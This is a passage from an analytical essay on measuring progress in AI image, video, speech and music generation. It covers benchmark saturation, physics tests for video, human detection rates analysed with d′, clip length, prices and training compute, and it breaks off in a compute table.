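"Constantly Improving Image Models Need Constantly Improving Benchmarks" argues that fixed tests lag behind the models because researchers can only write tests for abilities they have thought of. Users quickly found that 4o Image Gen could translate the label on a product photo or draw a receipt with a given total, but existing tests didn't include these tasks. On an earlier editing test, 4o Image Gen was only modestly better than BAGEL, the best open model of its type. On the editing requests in ECHO, the paper's own test, the relative gap was 3.2 times as large.

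The argument is convincing, but the 3.2 is not a good measure of missed progress. All the prompts come from posts about one model, and people tend to post its successes, as the researchers acknowledge. That model came first on the test. The three AI judges that did the scoring also agreed only weakly with five expert raters, with rank correlations between 0.05 and 0.12, where 1 is perfect agreement.

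ECHO also revealed new faults. Users complained that 4o Image Gen gave pictures a yellow tint and altered people's faces, and measurements confirmed both. An old test could miss these faults, as it missed the translated labels. ECHO compares models at one point in time, so it gives no growth rate, but it shows that scores on an old test can stay flat while what people use the models for changes a lot.

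### Physics in generated video

A clip can look real in every frame and still show something impossible. Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) test for this in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* They filmed 66 small experiments, such as a row of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle, recording each one twice from three angles for eight seconds. In their test, Physics-IQ, a model receives the first three seconds, or only the last frame of that footage, and generates the next five.

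Three of the four measures compare where, when and how much things move in the generated clip and the real one, and the fourth compares the clips pixel by pixel. The overlap in where things move is the area that moves in both clips divided by the area that moves in either. Two real takes of the same experiment overlap by only 67.8%, so the researchers score that level of agreement as 100. The best model, VideoPoet, had an overlap of 20.4%, or 30 on the adjusted scale, and a total score of 29.5.

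VideoPoet started from three seconds of footage. Among the models that started from a single frame, Runway's Gen-3 scored highest, at 22.8, and OpenAI's first Sora lowest, at 10.0. Yet Sora's clips looked the most real. A language model shown a real and a generated clip picked out Sora's fake only 55.6% of the time, when guessing would get 50%. Realism and physics scores were not significantly correlated across all eight entries, but eight is too few to rule out a correlation. Sora also lost points for cutting to new camera angles, which is a failure to follow instructions rather than an error in physics.

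The record has since doubled, but it is still far from the ceiling. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) put it at 62.6 in June 2026. The method that achieved that score, published in January, uses a second model during generation to favour physically plausible motion. Ordinary models have improved more slowly. In spring 2026, Rädsch and colleagues tested six newer models, giving each a single frame and the original prompts. The best, Wan 2.2, scored 35.4, compared with 22.8 for Gen-3 on the original test.

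Even that may be too precise, because a model's score can change while its name stays the same. OpenAI's Sora 2 scored 42.8 in October 2025, 13.5 in December and 12.7 in April 2026 with the same prompts. That drop of about 30 points is nearly as much as the record gained in a year. The later clips had much more unwanted camera movement, and better prompts raised the April score to 25.3. Rädsch and colleagues confirmed the drop but couldn't say what had changed in the service.

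The audit also found problems with the test. About 35% of the prompts were unclear or wrong, and 30% of the real clips contained movement unrelated to the experiment. When the researchers corrected both problems and changed the scoring formula, Wan 2.2 fell from first to third. A small lead on the original test is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

*VideoPhy-2* (2025) uses human judges instead of reference footage. Models generate clips of about 200 real-world actions, many from sport, and people judge whether each clip matches the prompt, whether it obeys everyday physics and which physical rules it breaks. On the harder prompts, the best model at release both matched the prompt and obeyed physics in only 22% of clips. Human judges can accept any plausible outcome, whereas Physics-IQ penalizes a ball that rolls realistically to a different place than in the reference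 footage. But the 22% is one starting measurement, and measuring a trend would require judging newer models to the same standard.

### Mazes and dances

Google DeepMind's *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025) tested the company's Veo 3 model on tasks that video generators aren't built for, such as tracing the edges in a photograph or solving a maze. Each task was a picture and an instruction, and the answer was an eight-second clip. The study covers more than 18,000 clips. To show how fast the models were improving, the researchers also ran Veo 2, which Google had announced five months before Veo 3.

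On mazes with a 5 × 5 grid, Veo 3 found a solution within ten attempts 78% of the time, compared with 14% for Veo 2. That is a very fast improvement, but its apparent size depends on the number of attempts allowed. If all the mazes were equally hard and every attempt independent, the success rates per attempt would be about 14% and 1.5%, so neither model was reliable on the first try. Veo also uses a language model to rewrite the prompt, and for some tasks the solution may have come from that model. Results from only two versions of Veo can't show whether progress is exponential.

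The Markup's *How we tested and evaluated AI-generated dance videos* (2026) describes a task that four leading video models all failed. Journalists from The Markup and CalMatters asked Sora 2, Veo 3.1, Kling 2.5 and MiniMax's Hailuo 2.3 for nine dances, including the Macarena, the chicken dance and the bird dance of the Cahuilla Band of Indians. They ran each prompt once per model. Somebody danced in 35 of the 36 clips, but none of the clips showed the requested dance. Giving the models step-by-step instructions didn't help.

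None of these 36 clips showed the correct dance, but realism was improving. Only 11 had visible glitches, such as limbs that melted and re-formed, which The Markup called a significant improvement on its first trials in late 2024. One choreographer found a Veo clip "staggeringly lifelike" even though it showed the wrong movement.

A zero also doesn't show how close the models were to succeeding. With 36 clips, a true success rate of up to about 8% could still produce no successes, and each dance is scored pass-or-fail, like MAGI-2's sudoku. CalMatters dates the tests to late 2025, before Seedance 2.0 and Gemini Omni overtook Veo 3.1 in the arenas, so only a retest with the same prompts could show whether dance has improved since.

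### When a harder test replaces a full one

Researchers stop using a test once most good models pass it. *Unlocking Complex Visual Generation via Closed-Loop Verified Reasoning* (2026) describes GenEval++, another successor to GenEval, as a response to saturated scores and inaccurate marking. Hu and colleagues give saturation as a reason for creating GenOlympiad, on which the best image model gets 23.9% of prompts fully right. Scores on each new test start low because its designers look for things that current models can't do.

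A model's odds of getting a prompt right are roughly 30 times higher on GenEval than on GenEval 2, judging by the eight models tested on both. According to the human judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image had odds of 13.5 to 1 on GenEval and 0.45 to 1 on GenEval 2, a ratio of 30. The ratio was 29 for Stable Diffusion 2.1, a far weaker model, and between 15 and 37 for all eight.

Between the oldest and newest of these models, the odds on GenEval roughly tripled each year. The table illustrates what the odds would be if they had tripled exactly each year and continued to do so, but it is not a forecast.

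| End of year | Odds on GenEval | GenEval score | GenEval 2 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.74 | 43% | 2% |
| 2023 | 2.2 | 69% | 7% |
| 2024 | 6.7 | 87% | 18% |
| 2025 | 20 | 95% | 40% |
| 2026 | 60 | 98% | 67% |
| 2027 | 180 | 99% | 86% |
| 2028 | 540 | 99.8% | 95% |

Suppose the odds of a correct image triple every year, and researchers report GenEval until the end of 2025 and then switch to GenEval 2. The published scores run 43, 69, 87 and 95, then drop to 40 and rise to 67, 86 and 95. Progress appears to flatten, start again from a low level and flatten a second time, even though the odds grew at the same rate throughout. The second climb continues an improvement that began in 2022, before GenEval 2 existed.

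This is why a saturated test is poor evidence that image generation has stopped improving. But that doesn't mean progress is exponential. A series of S-curves would also appear if the odds grew more slowly each year, since designers could make each new test only slightly harder than the last. A test that saturates sooner than its predecessor doesn't prove acceleration either, because it may have been easier to begin with or the newer systems may get more attempts. To tell these cases apart, evaluators have to run the same models on the old and new tests, as Kamath and colleagues did, and keep testing old models after interest in them fades.

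Even then, the result applies only to the abilities tested. OpenAI's GPT Image 1 got 1.3% of GenOlympiad's spatial reasoning prompts fully right, and GPT Image 2.5 got 18.4%. For prompts that test knowledge of the world, such as flags and time differences, the share rose only from 3.9% to 6.8%. The average over all nine categories rose from 5.2% to 14.9%, and it would have risen faster if the test had included more spatial prompts.

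## Comparisons with real photographs, footage and recordings

A picture can include everything in the prompt and still look fake, so researchers also test whether people can tell generated media from real media. Real photographs and recordings provide a fixed reference point, whereas in an arena a model is compared with current rivals. Speech researchers have made such comparisons the longest and were reporting "human-level" results by 2022.

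### Speech

In a mean opinion score (MOS) test, listeners rate one recording at a time, usually from 1 to 5, and the researchers average the ratings. In *Computational Narrative Understanding for Expressive Text-to-Speech* (2025), for example, listeners rated how human each clip sounded, in half-point steps, and were told to ignore emotion and intonation. Real recordings tend to score about 4.5, so the practical ceiling is below 5.

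A side-by-side test is more sensitive. Listeners hear a real and a generated version of the same sentence in random order and rate the difference from −3 to 3. An average of zero means they had no overall preference.

The table compares three systems with real English recordings. *WaveNet* (van den Oord, Dieleman and colleagues, 2016) describes DeepMind's WaveNet, which builds a sound wave one sample at a time. *Natural TTS Synthesis by Conditioning WaveNet on Mel Spectrogram Predictions* (Shen, Pang and colleagues, 2017) describes Google's Tacotron 2. *NaturalSpeech* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes Microsoft's system.

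| Date | System | MOS, generated | MOS, real | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sep 2016 | Best older system in WaveNet's test | 3.86 | 4.55 | 0.69 |
| Sep 2016 | WaveNet | 4.21 | 4.55 | 0.34 |
| Dec 2017 | Tacotron 2 | 4.53 | 4.58 | 0.06 |
| May 2022 | NaturalSpeech | 4.56 | 4.58 | 0.02 |

WaveNet halved the gap between listeners' ratings of synthetic and recorded speech, and Tacotron 2 closed most of the rest 15 months later. But the two tests used different listeners and voices, and a WaveNet system scored 4.21 in the first and 4.34 in the second. Since 2017 the gap has also been smaller than the margins of error, so these scores can't show what kind of curve progress in synthetic speech has followed.

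Mean opinion scores (MOS) also didn't reflect a difference that listeners could hear. When Shen and colleagues played Tacotron 2's speech side by side with the recordings, listeners preferred the recordings by 0.27 points, mainly because the model sometimes mispronounced a word.

Tan and colleagues defined a text-to-speech system as human-level on a test set if listeners' ratings of its speech don't differ significantly from their ratings of the recordings. NaturalSpeech met this standard, scoring −0.01 in side-by-side comparisons with the recordings. The result applies only to the LJSpeech test set, in which one woman reads isolated sentences from non-fiction books in clips of up to about ten seconds.

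Even that result may depend on the listeners and the clips. *StyleTTS 2*, a 2023 paper from a Columbia University team, reported that its system beat the LJSpeech recordings by 0.28 points and NaturalSpeech by 1.07. If one gap can be subtracted from the other, NaturalSpeech would be 0.79 points worse than the recordings, not level with them. The team suspected that the real clips sounded odd because they were fragments of a longer narration. On a collection of unconnected sentences, its system only tied with the recordings.

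Microsoft's next claim covered voices that the model hadn't heard in training. In *VALL-E 2*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave the model three seconds of someone's speech and had it read new sentences in that voice. They reported human parity on two collections of short read sentences. One collection, LibriSpeech, is a fairly easy target because it consists of audiobook recordings by volunteers. *SynTTS-Commands* (2025) reproduces results in which Alibaba's CosyVoice 2 scores higher for naturalness than the real LibriSpeech recordings, which score only 3.84. But a program probably calculated those scores, so they are weak evidence of what listeners would think.

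These results still left room for improvement. Voters in the speech arena kept preferring newer voices, and the record score rose fastest after late 2025, more than three years after NaturalSpeech.

AI voices have a much harder time sounding human in conversation than when reading aloud. Li, Gao and colleagues (*Human or Machine?*, 2026) recorded volunteers talking with nine voice systems, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for 20 to 60 seconds at a time. Another 397 people listened and decided whether the second speaker was a person. They judged real people to be human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese, but judged the nine systems to be human only 7% to 31% of the time.

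The setup favored the machines. The researchers evened out the pauses between speakers, discarded dialogues in which a system revealed that it was a machine, and left out many human dialogues with interruptions, which most systems can't imitate. The systems were recognizable mainly by their mechanical rhythm, weak or misplaced stress, and lack of "um"s and audible breaths. They scored close to people on logic and on remembering what had been said. These judgments date from September 2025 or earlier, so they don't cover the voice systems of 2026.

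### Separating skill from suspicion

In most experiments with pictures and clips, viewers have the simpler task of judging whether each item is real or AI-generated. The share of right answers is easy to understand, but it reflects both how well viewers can tell real from fake and how readily they answer "AI". A viewer with no skill who calls everything AI will still catch every fake, but will misjudge every real photograph.

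Signal detection theory separates skill from suspicion. Suppose each item gives the viewer an impression of how artificial it looks. For real items, these impressions form a bell curve, and for generated items they form another one with the same spread but a higher average. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"). The viewer answers "AI" whenever the impression passes some cut-off. If the cut-off is halfway between the averages, the viewer is unbiased, and the chance of a right answer is

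$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi(d'/2)$$

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point *x* standard deviations above its average. A more suspicious viewer has a lower cut-off, catches more fakes and misjudges more real items, but has the same d′. To calculate d′ from an experiment, researchers use

$$d' = z(\text{share of fakes called AI}) - z(\text{share of real items called AI})$$

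where *z* is the inverse of Φ. If viewers catch 76% of fakes and wrongly accuse 26% of real photographs, d′ is 0.71 + 0.64 = 1.35.

In this model, d′ has equal units and a true zero, where the two sets look the same to the viewer. An experiment could therefore test a claim such as "d′ for portraits halves every year".

### Images

Das's Epoch AI analysis, *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, is the closest to an experiment that shows people pictures from old and new generators under the same conditions. US adults recognized pictures from early Midjourney models as AI-generated about 71% of the time, but only 54% for pictures from models released since 2025.

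How much d′ fell depends on how people judged the real photographs. If both figures are the overall accuracy of unbiased viewers, d′ fell from 1.1 to 0.2. If they are shares of fakes caught, and viewers judged all the fakes against the same photographs with the same cut-off for calling an image fake, d′ fell by only 0.45. In that case, 54% needn't be close to chance, because viewers who catch 54% of fakes while calling only 20% of real photographs fake have a d′ of 0.94. Either way, two groups of models are enough to show the direction of change but not the shape of the curve.

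A smaller study had a similar result. In *What you see is not what you get anymore*, Högemann, Betke and Thomas had 104 people classify 50 pictures of landscapes, buildings and interiors. The study covered five generators, and *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) reports that people did substantially worse on pictures from the more advanced ones.

Results from separate studies are much less consistent. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Seeing is not always believing*, gave 50 people 100 questions each. Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, ran the largest experiment, on a public website over seven months. Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues (2025), in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, analysed a week of play in a Microsoft online quiz. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify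 AI-generated images*, and Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, ran two more recent experiments. For Kim and Kim's data, the d′ below is calculated from the separate accuracies for real and generated portraits in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026). Where only overall accuracy is available, the calculation assumes that viewers had no bias towards answering "real" or "generated".

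| Date | Study | People | Generated pictures | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Lu and colleagues | 50 | Photorealistic, various subjects | 61% | 0.6 |
| Feb–Jun 2024 | Kamali and colleagues, main phase | 37,568 | People, by Midjourney 5 and 6, Firefly 2 and Stable Diffusion | 76% on fakes, 74% on real | 1.3 |
| Aug 2024 | Roca and colleagues | 12,500 | Various, by DALL·E 3, Midjourney 6, Stable Diffusion 3 and others | 62% | 0.6 |
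| 2025 | Pavão | 165 | Difficult cases by Midjourney | 54% | 0.2 |
| Aug 2025–Jan 2026 | Kim and Kim | 1,664 | Portraits by ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 | 85% | 2.1 |

The studies' choice of pictures explains these rows better than a trend over time, which would mean that AI pictures were more convincing in 2023 than in late 2025. Pavão deliberately used difficult pictures. Kamali and colleagues picked the 450 most realistic from more than 3,000, then left out any that over 90% of people had judged correctly. In a second phase, they used pictures that nobody had hand-picked and found that hand-picking plays a significant role in how well people judge them.

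The AI-generated portraits in Kim and Kim's study, by contrast, may have had a recognizable look. Participants who said they relied on skin texture or a "painting-like" appearance did better than the rest. Users have also complained about a yellow tint in ChatGPT-4o's images, although participants were right less often about its portraits (80.4%) than about Imagen 3's (88.9%).

Roca and colleagues' quiz shows most clearly why people's accuracy at spotting fakes shouldn't be treated as a measure of technical progress. The only fakes that fooled people more than half the time were faces made by GANs, which are an older technology than diffusion models, and real photographs in which a model had replaced a single object. The researchers suspect that people have learned to recognize the glossy style of Midjourney and DALL·E, whereas the GAN faces look like amateur snapshots. The hardest picture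 in the quiz was a real archive photograph of American troops in Afghanistan, with strange light and a helicopter whose rotor blades seem frozen. Only 12.6% of players believed it was real.

Viewers can also get better at spotting AI images. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), people caught 42% of AI images at first and 56% after seeing some examples, while their accuracy on real images rose from 78% to 82%. Their d′, a measure of how well they told the two apart, rose from about 0.6 to 1.1 with no change in the generators. Training can have a larger effect. Macdonald (2026), in *Six features can help you spot AI-generated faces*, reports on an experiment in which training nearly doubled people's accuracy, and Yildirim (2026), in *Scientists Think This Is the Best Way to Detect AI Slop Imagery*, writes that some participants became almost perfect.

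Among Kim and Kim's phone users, accuracy also fell with age, by 0.6 percentage points per year, or 24 points between ages 20 and 60. That is more than the 17-point difference between early and recent models in Epoch AI's analysis, so comparing two studies with different age groups could easily hide a real trend or suggest a false one.

### Video

In *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), Xue, Qian and colleagues tested 973 American adults in November 2025. Each watched 18 silent clips of everyday scenes, such as cats playing or glaciers melting. Half were real and half came from Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. Participants judged 62.5% of the clips correctly, with an average d′ of 0.66 and almost no bias towards answering "real" or "generated". The researchers had screened the generated clips for realism, and removing the sound may have made some of them harder to spot.

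In a smaller experiment by Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026), in *Synthetic Realities*, people's ability to detect fake videos differed greatly between videos made in different ways. The 87 participants correctly identified 64% of the real clips, 79% of the clips that a model had animated from a still picture, and only 43% of those made from text alone. The overall accuracy of 60% therefore doesn't describe either group of fakes well. The d′ values are about 1.2 for the clips animated from a picture and 0.2 for those made from text. The study used three generators (Veo 3, LTX Video and Wan VACE) for three techniques, so some of the difference may come from the generator and not the technique.

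*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) covers nearly 18,000 clips, some real and the rest from nine generators. Reviewers identified 60.3% of the generated clips as generated and 71.9% of the real ones as real. An answer of "uncertain" counted as a failure, so both figures are lower than they would be if reviewers had been forced to guess.

Accuracy was already close to 60% before any of these generators existed. Roca and colleagues cite two studies with that result, Köbis and colleagues' *Fooled twice* (2021) and Somoray and Miller's *Providing detection strategies to improve human detection of deepfakes* (2023). Those tests used deepfakes, typically real footage in which software had changed a person's face, whereas by 2025 the generators were making the whole scene. A chart of accuracy from 2021 to 2026 would be flat, even though the software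 could do far more by the end of that period.

### Voices and music

*Warning: Humans cannot reliably detect speech deepfakes* (Mai, Bray and colleagues, 2023) tested 529 people with English and Mandarin clips from VITS, a 2021 speech model. Listeners detected 73% of the fakes. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) used commercial voices from ElevenLabs. Listeners judged 62% of real voices to be human, compared with 58% of clones of particular people and 41% of AI voices that weren't copies of anyone.

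Measured by d′, the clones were only 0.1 away from real voices and the other AI voices were about 0.5 away. This fits with Kamali and colleagues' review of earlier research, which reports that listeners in 2020 still rated synthetic voices below human ones, but that later studies found people couldn't tell 20-second recordings apart. Synthetic voices have very likely improved, but the studies differ too much in languages, speakers and questions to calculate a rate. The results for short recordings don't conflict with the poor results in conversation, where a system also has to respond to what the other person says and how they say it.

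The best-known figure for music, that 97% of people can't tell AI songs from human ones, comes from a survey that the streaming service Deezer (2025) commissioned from the polling company Ipsos. In October 2025, 9,000 adults in eight countries heard three tracks, two of them fully AI-generated, and said which were AI. Deezer reports that 97% "failed", apparently meaning that they didn't get all three right.

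That test is easy to fail. Someone who guesses at random on each track will fail 87.5% of the time, and an unbiased listener with a d′ of 1, who classifies about 69% of single tracks correctly, will fail 67% of the time. Surprisingly, people did worse than random guessing. If they had to answer for every track, they must have strongly favored one answer or been misled by these particular songs.

A bias towards calling tracks real could produce this result by itself. Listeners who can't hear any difference and call each track AI 19% of the time will get all three right 3% of the time. So will listeners with a d′ of 1 who call 18% of AI tracks and 3% of real ones AI. The 97% failure rate is therefore compatible with no ability to hear the difference, and also with moderate ability and a reluctance to call tracks AI. If "don't know" was an allowed answer and counted as a failure, the figure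 would be even less informative.

Three tracks is also a very small sample. TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025) reports that all three were rock and that the human-made one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy. Other songs might have given quite a different percentage.

Deezer called its survey the first of its kind, so it has no earlier result to compare with. Wendel (2026), announcing the second edition in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, emphasizes playlists instead. Wendel reports that 74% of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music, while 57% of new Deezer subscribers had at least one such track in theirs. These are different groups of people, but the percentages suggest that many listeners don't notice AI music when nobody asks them to look for it.

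### How steady progress can look like a takeoff

Accuracy doesn't fall in proportion to d′. The table compares two hypothetical series of generators, both judged by an unbiased viewer. Each release lowers d′ by 1 in the first series and halves it in the second.

| Release | d′ falls by 1 | Accuracy | d′ halves | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 98% | 4 | 98% |
| 2 | 3 | 93% | 2 | 84% |
| 3 | 2 | 84% | 1 | 69% |
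| 4 | 1 | 69% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 5 | 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 55% |

In the first series, d′ falls by the same amount with each release, but accuracy drops by 4 points, then 9, 15 and 19. Viewers still catch nearly all the fakes in the first two releases, so they have little reason to think that much is changing. Two releases later they are wrong almost a third of the time, and after one more they are guessing. This steady improvement would feel to them like a sudden takeoff.

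In the second series, d′ decays exponentially, but accuracy drops by 14, 15, 9 and 5 points, so progress seems to slow after the third release. Someone who saw only the accuracies could easily mistake the linear series for an exponential one and conclude that progress in the exponential series was slowing.

Neither series is a prediction of how real generators will perform. Epoch AI's two figures fit both patterns, and no other comparison here reports d′ for several generations of models using the same viewers and the same real pictures.

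The transition is also more gradual for individual pictures than for the average. In Kamali and colleagues' experiment, participants' accuracy ranged from 32% to 99% depending on the fake. People who post AI pictures can choose their best ones, so convincing fakes circulate well before the typical output is convincing. People who see mostly hand-picked fakes will therefore think the takeoff came earlier than people who use the generator themselves, who may still get visible errors such as hands with six fingers.

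Once accuracy falls to 50%, the test can't measure further progress, and it becomes insensitive even earlier. A d′ of 0.1 corresponds to 52% accuracy, and distinguishing that from guessing takes about 2,500 independent judgments. Halving d′ raises the number of judgments needed to about 10,000.

Accuracy can fall below 50% even without bias. Kim and Kim cite earlier research in which people judged some AI faces to be human more often than they did actual human faces. In that case d′ is negative, which means the generated faces fit people's idea of a real face better than real faces do. A negative d′ doesn't indicate greater realism, because a generator that copied real faces perfectly would have a d′ of zero.

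## Clip length, price and training compute

Clip length, price and training compute can keep changing long after viewers do no better than chance at telling real from fake. A clip can always get longer and a price can always halve again, so any of these quantities could follow an exponential curve for years.

### Clip length

Native clip length is the longest video a model makes in a single generation. Demonstrations can overstate it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's stunning video generation debut Sora feels like a GPT-4 moment*, OpenAI showed clips of up to a minute from its first Sora model in February 2024, when only a selected group could use it. The investment firm BOND dates the public release to December 2024. OpenAI then limited clips to 20 seconds, even on its most expensive plan.

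| Date | Model | Native clip length | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Gen-2 (Runway) | 2 seconds | Released |
| Feb 2024 | Sora (OpenAI) | 60 seconds | Demonstration |
| Dec 2024 | Sora | 20 seconds | Released |
| Oct 2025 | Veo 3.1 (Google) | 8 seconds | Released |
| Feb 2026 | Kling 3.0 (Kuaishou) | 15 seconds | Released |
| Early 2026 | Seedance 2.0 (ByteDance) | 15 seconds | Released |
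| Jul 2026 | FLUX 3 | 20 seconds | Early access |
| Jul 2026 | Seedance 2.5 | 30 seconds | Released |
| Oct 2026 | Kling 4.0 | 30 seconds | Released |
| Nov 2026 | MAGI-2 (Sand.ai) | 30 seconds | Released |

The length for Gen-2 comes from an article on the website of HKCERT, Hong Kong's computer emergency response team, about a mock beer commercial made in two-second pieces. The news site ForkLog quotes Kling's post about version 3.0. The limits of Veo 3.1 and FLUX 3 come from a list by invideo (2026), which sells video tools. The sources for the 30-second models are ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026), Sand.ai's *MAGI-2* and, for Kling 4.0, 杨 (2026), *可灵AI新一代模型Kling 4.0正式上线，支持最高10-bit HDR、30秒原生直出*.

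A straight line fitted to the clip lengths of the eight released products on a logarithmic axis gives a doubling time of about 12 months. But this estimate depends heavily on Gen-2. The doubling time is 21 months without Gen-2 and 10 months if only Sora is dropped. The clips in the beer commercial may also have been shorter than Gen-2 allowed. If Gen-2's real limit was four seconds, the doubling time is 16 months.

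The maximum length of clips on sale grew tenfold in the 19 months to December 2024, then by only 50% in the next 20 months. Kling's own limit doubled between February and October 2026, and Seedance's doubled even faster, but part of that rise was catching up with a length that OpenAI had offered since 2024.

Companies set limits on clip length partly for commercial reasons, so the limits don't purely measure what the models can do. According to invideo, the most common limit in August 2026 was 15 seconds. Veo 3.1 led Arena's leaderboard at the end of 2025 with clips of at most eight seconds.

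### Why length is expensive

A video model built on a transformer divides a clip into tokens, each covering a small area of the picture over a short time. The model compares every token with every other in a step called attention, which keeps details such as the color of a coat consistent from the first frame to the last. If each second takes 1,000 tokens, a 15-second clip needs 225 million comparisons and a 30-second clip needs 900 million, four times as many for twice the length.

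The rest of the network handles each token separately, so doubling the clip length only doubles its computation. If attention makes up half of the computation at 15 seconds, the total triples at 30. As clips get longer, attention makes up more of the total, and each further doubling in length multiplies the total by a factor closer to four.

Clip length could still grow exponentially. If developers could use four times as much computation per clip every year, clip length could double every year even with full attention. Under the scaling laws for quality, however, the same exponential growth in compute brings smaller gains each year.

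Comparing each new frame only with recent ones takes less compute. Compute then rises in proportion to length, but the model loses information about what happened earlier. Joining clips has a similar weakness, because the model generates each continuation from the clip before it. Veo 3.1 can add seven seconds up to 20 times, for a total of 148 seconds, but only at 720p. invideo puts Kling 3.0's limit for joined clips at about three minutes, and reviewers report that the picture drifts after two. Kling 4.0 doubled the native length but allows only two minutes of joined video, so the maximum joined length fell if both figures are right.

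Google Research's *Automating coherent long-form video generation* (2026) presents a system in which several AI agents plan and check a long video together. It is meant to prevent "identity drift", in which a character gradually changes appearance, and errors that spread from one step to the next. Film-makers can handle these problems more simply by cutting to another shot. The Dor Brothers, a Berlin studio, assembled a 14-minute film from short Seedance clips in February 2026, so we can infer little about a generator from the length of a finished film.

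### Interactive worlds

World models generate a scene frame by frame while a user moves through it. Google DeepMind's Genie series has the clearest record of duration, but "duration" can mean the length of a session or how far back the model's memory extends.

| Model | Date | Length of session | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genie 2 | Dec 2024 | 10–20 seconds, or up to a minute | About 10 seconds |
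| Genie 3 | Aug 2025 | Several minutes | Up to a minute |
| Genie 4 | Oct 2026 | Two minutes | – |

When Genie 2 was announced, Willison (2024) noted that it could remember parts of the world that were out of view and draw them correctly when they reappeared. TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind’s Genie 3* (2025) puts that memory at around ten seconds and notes that Genie 2 didn't run in real time. An article quoted by Human Progress puts the length of Genie 2's sessions at 10 to 20 seconds, but one quoted by OODA Loop puts it at up to a minute. Genie 3 runs in real time, and The Decoder reports that it takes up to a minute of earlier scenery into account and stays consistent for "multiple minutes".

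*Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced a successor to Genie 3 that has sound and better physics. *谷歌新一代世界模型 Genie 4 发布，可生成 120 秒时长内容* (杨, 2026) reports that a session now lasts two minutes, up from about one. DeepMind had reported several minutes for Genie 3, so the one-minute figure probably refers to Project Genie, the version that Google opened to American subscribers in January 2026, as *Project Genie* (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026) announced.

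The trend depends on which figures we use. Memory grew about sixfold in the eight months from Genie 2 to Genie 3, which would be a doubling every three months. If we take the highest figure for Genie 2 and the subscriber limit for Genie 3, session length stayed at one minute for over a year and then doubled once. Three models are too few to tell which trend better predicts the next model.

### Prices

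To track price fairly, we have to follow the cost of the cheapest model at a fixed level of quality. Arena lists the median cost per video next to each rating, so we can try this roughly with its leaderboard of 1 December 2026.

| Model | Rating | Median cost per video |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | 1541 | $0.70 |
| Seedance 2.5 (720p) | 1487 | $2.31 |
| Seedance 2.0 (720p) | 1480 | $1.66 |
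| Sora 2 Pro | 1368 | $0.80 |
| Veo 3.1 with audio | 1364 | $3.20 |
| Wan 2.6 | 1325 | $0.45 |
| Seedance 1.5 Pro | 1257 | $0.42 |

A video from Veo 3.1, from October 2025, costs $3.20, or 40 cents a second if the clip runs for the full eight seconds. The cheapest model on the leaderboard rated at least as highly is Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, at 70 cents a video. The price of a video of that quality fell by 78% in just under 14 months, halving about every six months.

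But Sora 2 Pro came out in the same month as Veo 3.1, has nearly the same rating and costs 80 cents. Starting from that price, the drop is only 12.5%, and at that rate the price would take almost six years to halve. The first calculation mostly reflects how expensive Google's older model was compared with its rivals. Both calculations also assume that the listed prices match the launch prices, and they compare prices per video, though the videos may differ in length and resolution.

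Some good models have become more expensive. Seedance's cost per video rose from 42 cents for version 1.5 Pro to $1.66 for 2.0 and $2.31 for 2.5. The last increase reflects a higher price per token as well as longer clips. TMTPost's *价格从“元”降到“分”，AI视频的下半场开打了* (2026) compares ByteDance's price lists for 720p video without reference material and finds that the price per million tokens rose from 46 to 70 yuan.

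According to the same article, entry prices for leading Chinese video models have dropped from whole yuan to hundredths of a yuan per second. Its main example is Vidu Q4 Preview, which was on sale from 0.09 yuan a second, but that was a launch offer. Through the developer API, 720p video made from an image cost about 0.6 yuan a second (roughly 8 US cents), compared with 0.63 for the previous model, Q3 Pro. Kling charged about 0.9 yuan a second for 720p, 1.2 for 1080p and 3 for 4K, so the choice of resolution can affect what a buyer pays more than a year of price changes.

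Image prices haven't fallen steadily either. OpenAI charged developers 2 cents for a standard square picture from DALL·E 2 in 2022 and 4 cents for one from DALL·E 3 in 2023. In 2025 a square picture from GPT Image 1 cost about 19 cents at the highest quality setting and 2 cents at the lowest. Buyers almost certainly got a better picture for 2 cents in 2025 than in 2022, but that is a gain in quality at a fixed price. Measuring how the price of a fixed quality changed would require quality ratings for every setting.

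### Training compute

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of notable AI models of all kinds has grown 4.7-fold a year since 2010 (90% confidence interval: 4.3 to 5.2). The fourfold growth in the earlier scaling examples is therefore realistic for AI in general, but it is much less clear whether it holds for media models.

| Date | Model | Output | Estimated FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2021 | DALL·E (OpenAI) | Images | 4.7 × 10^22 |
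| Apr 2022 | Stable Diffusion | Images | 5.0 × 10^22 |
| Apr 2022 | DALL·E 2 (OpenAI) | Images | 3.4 × 10^23 |
| Jun 2022 | Parti (Google) | Images | 5.1 × 10^23 |
| Feb 2024 | Stable Diffusion 3 | Images | 5.0 × 10^22 |
| Oct 2024 | Movie Gen Video (Meta) | Video | 1.6 × 10^24 |

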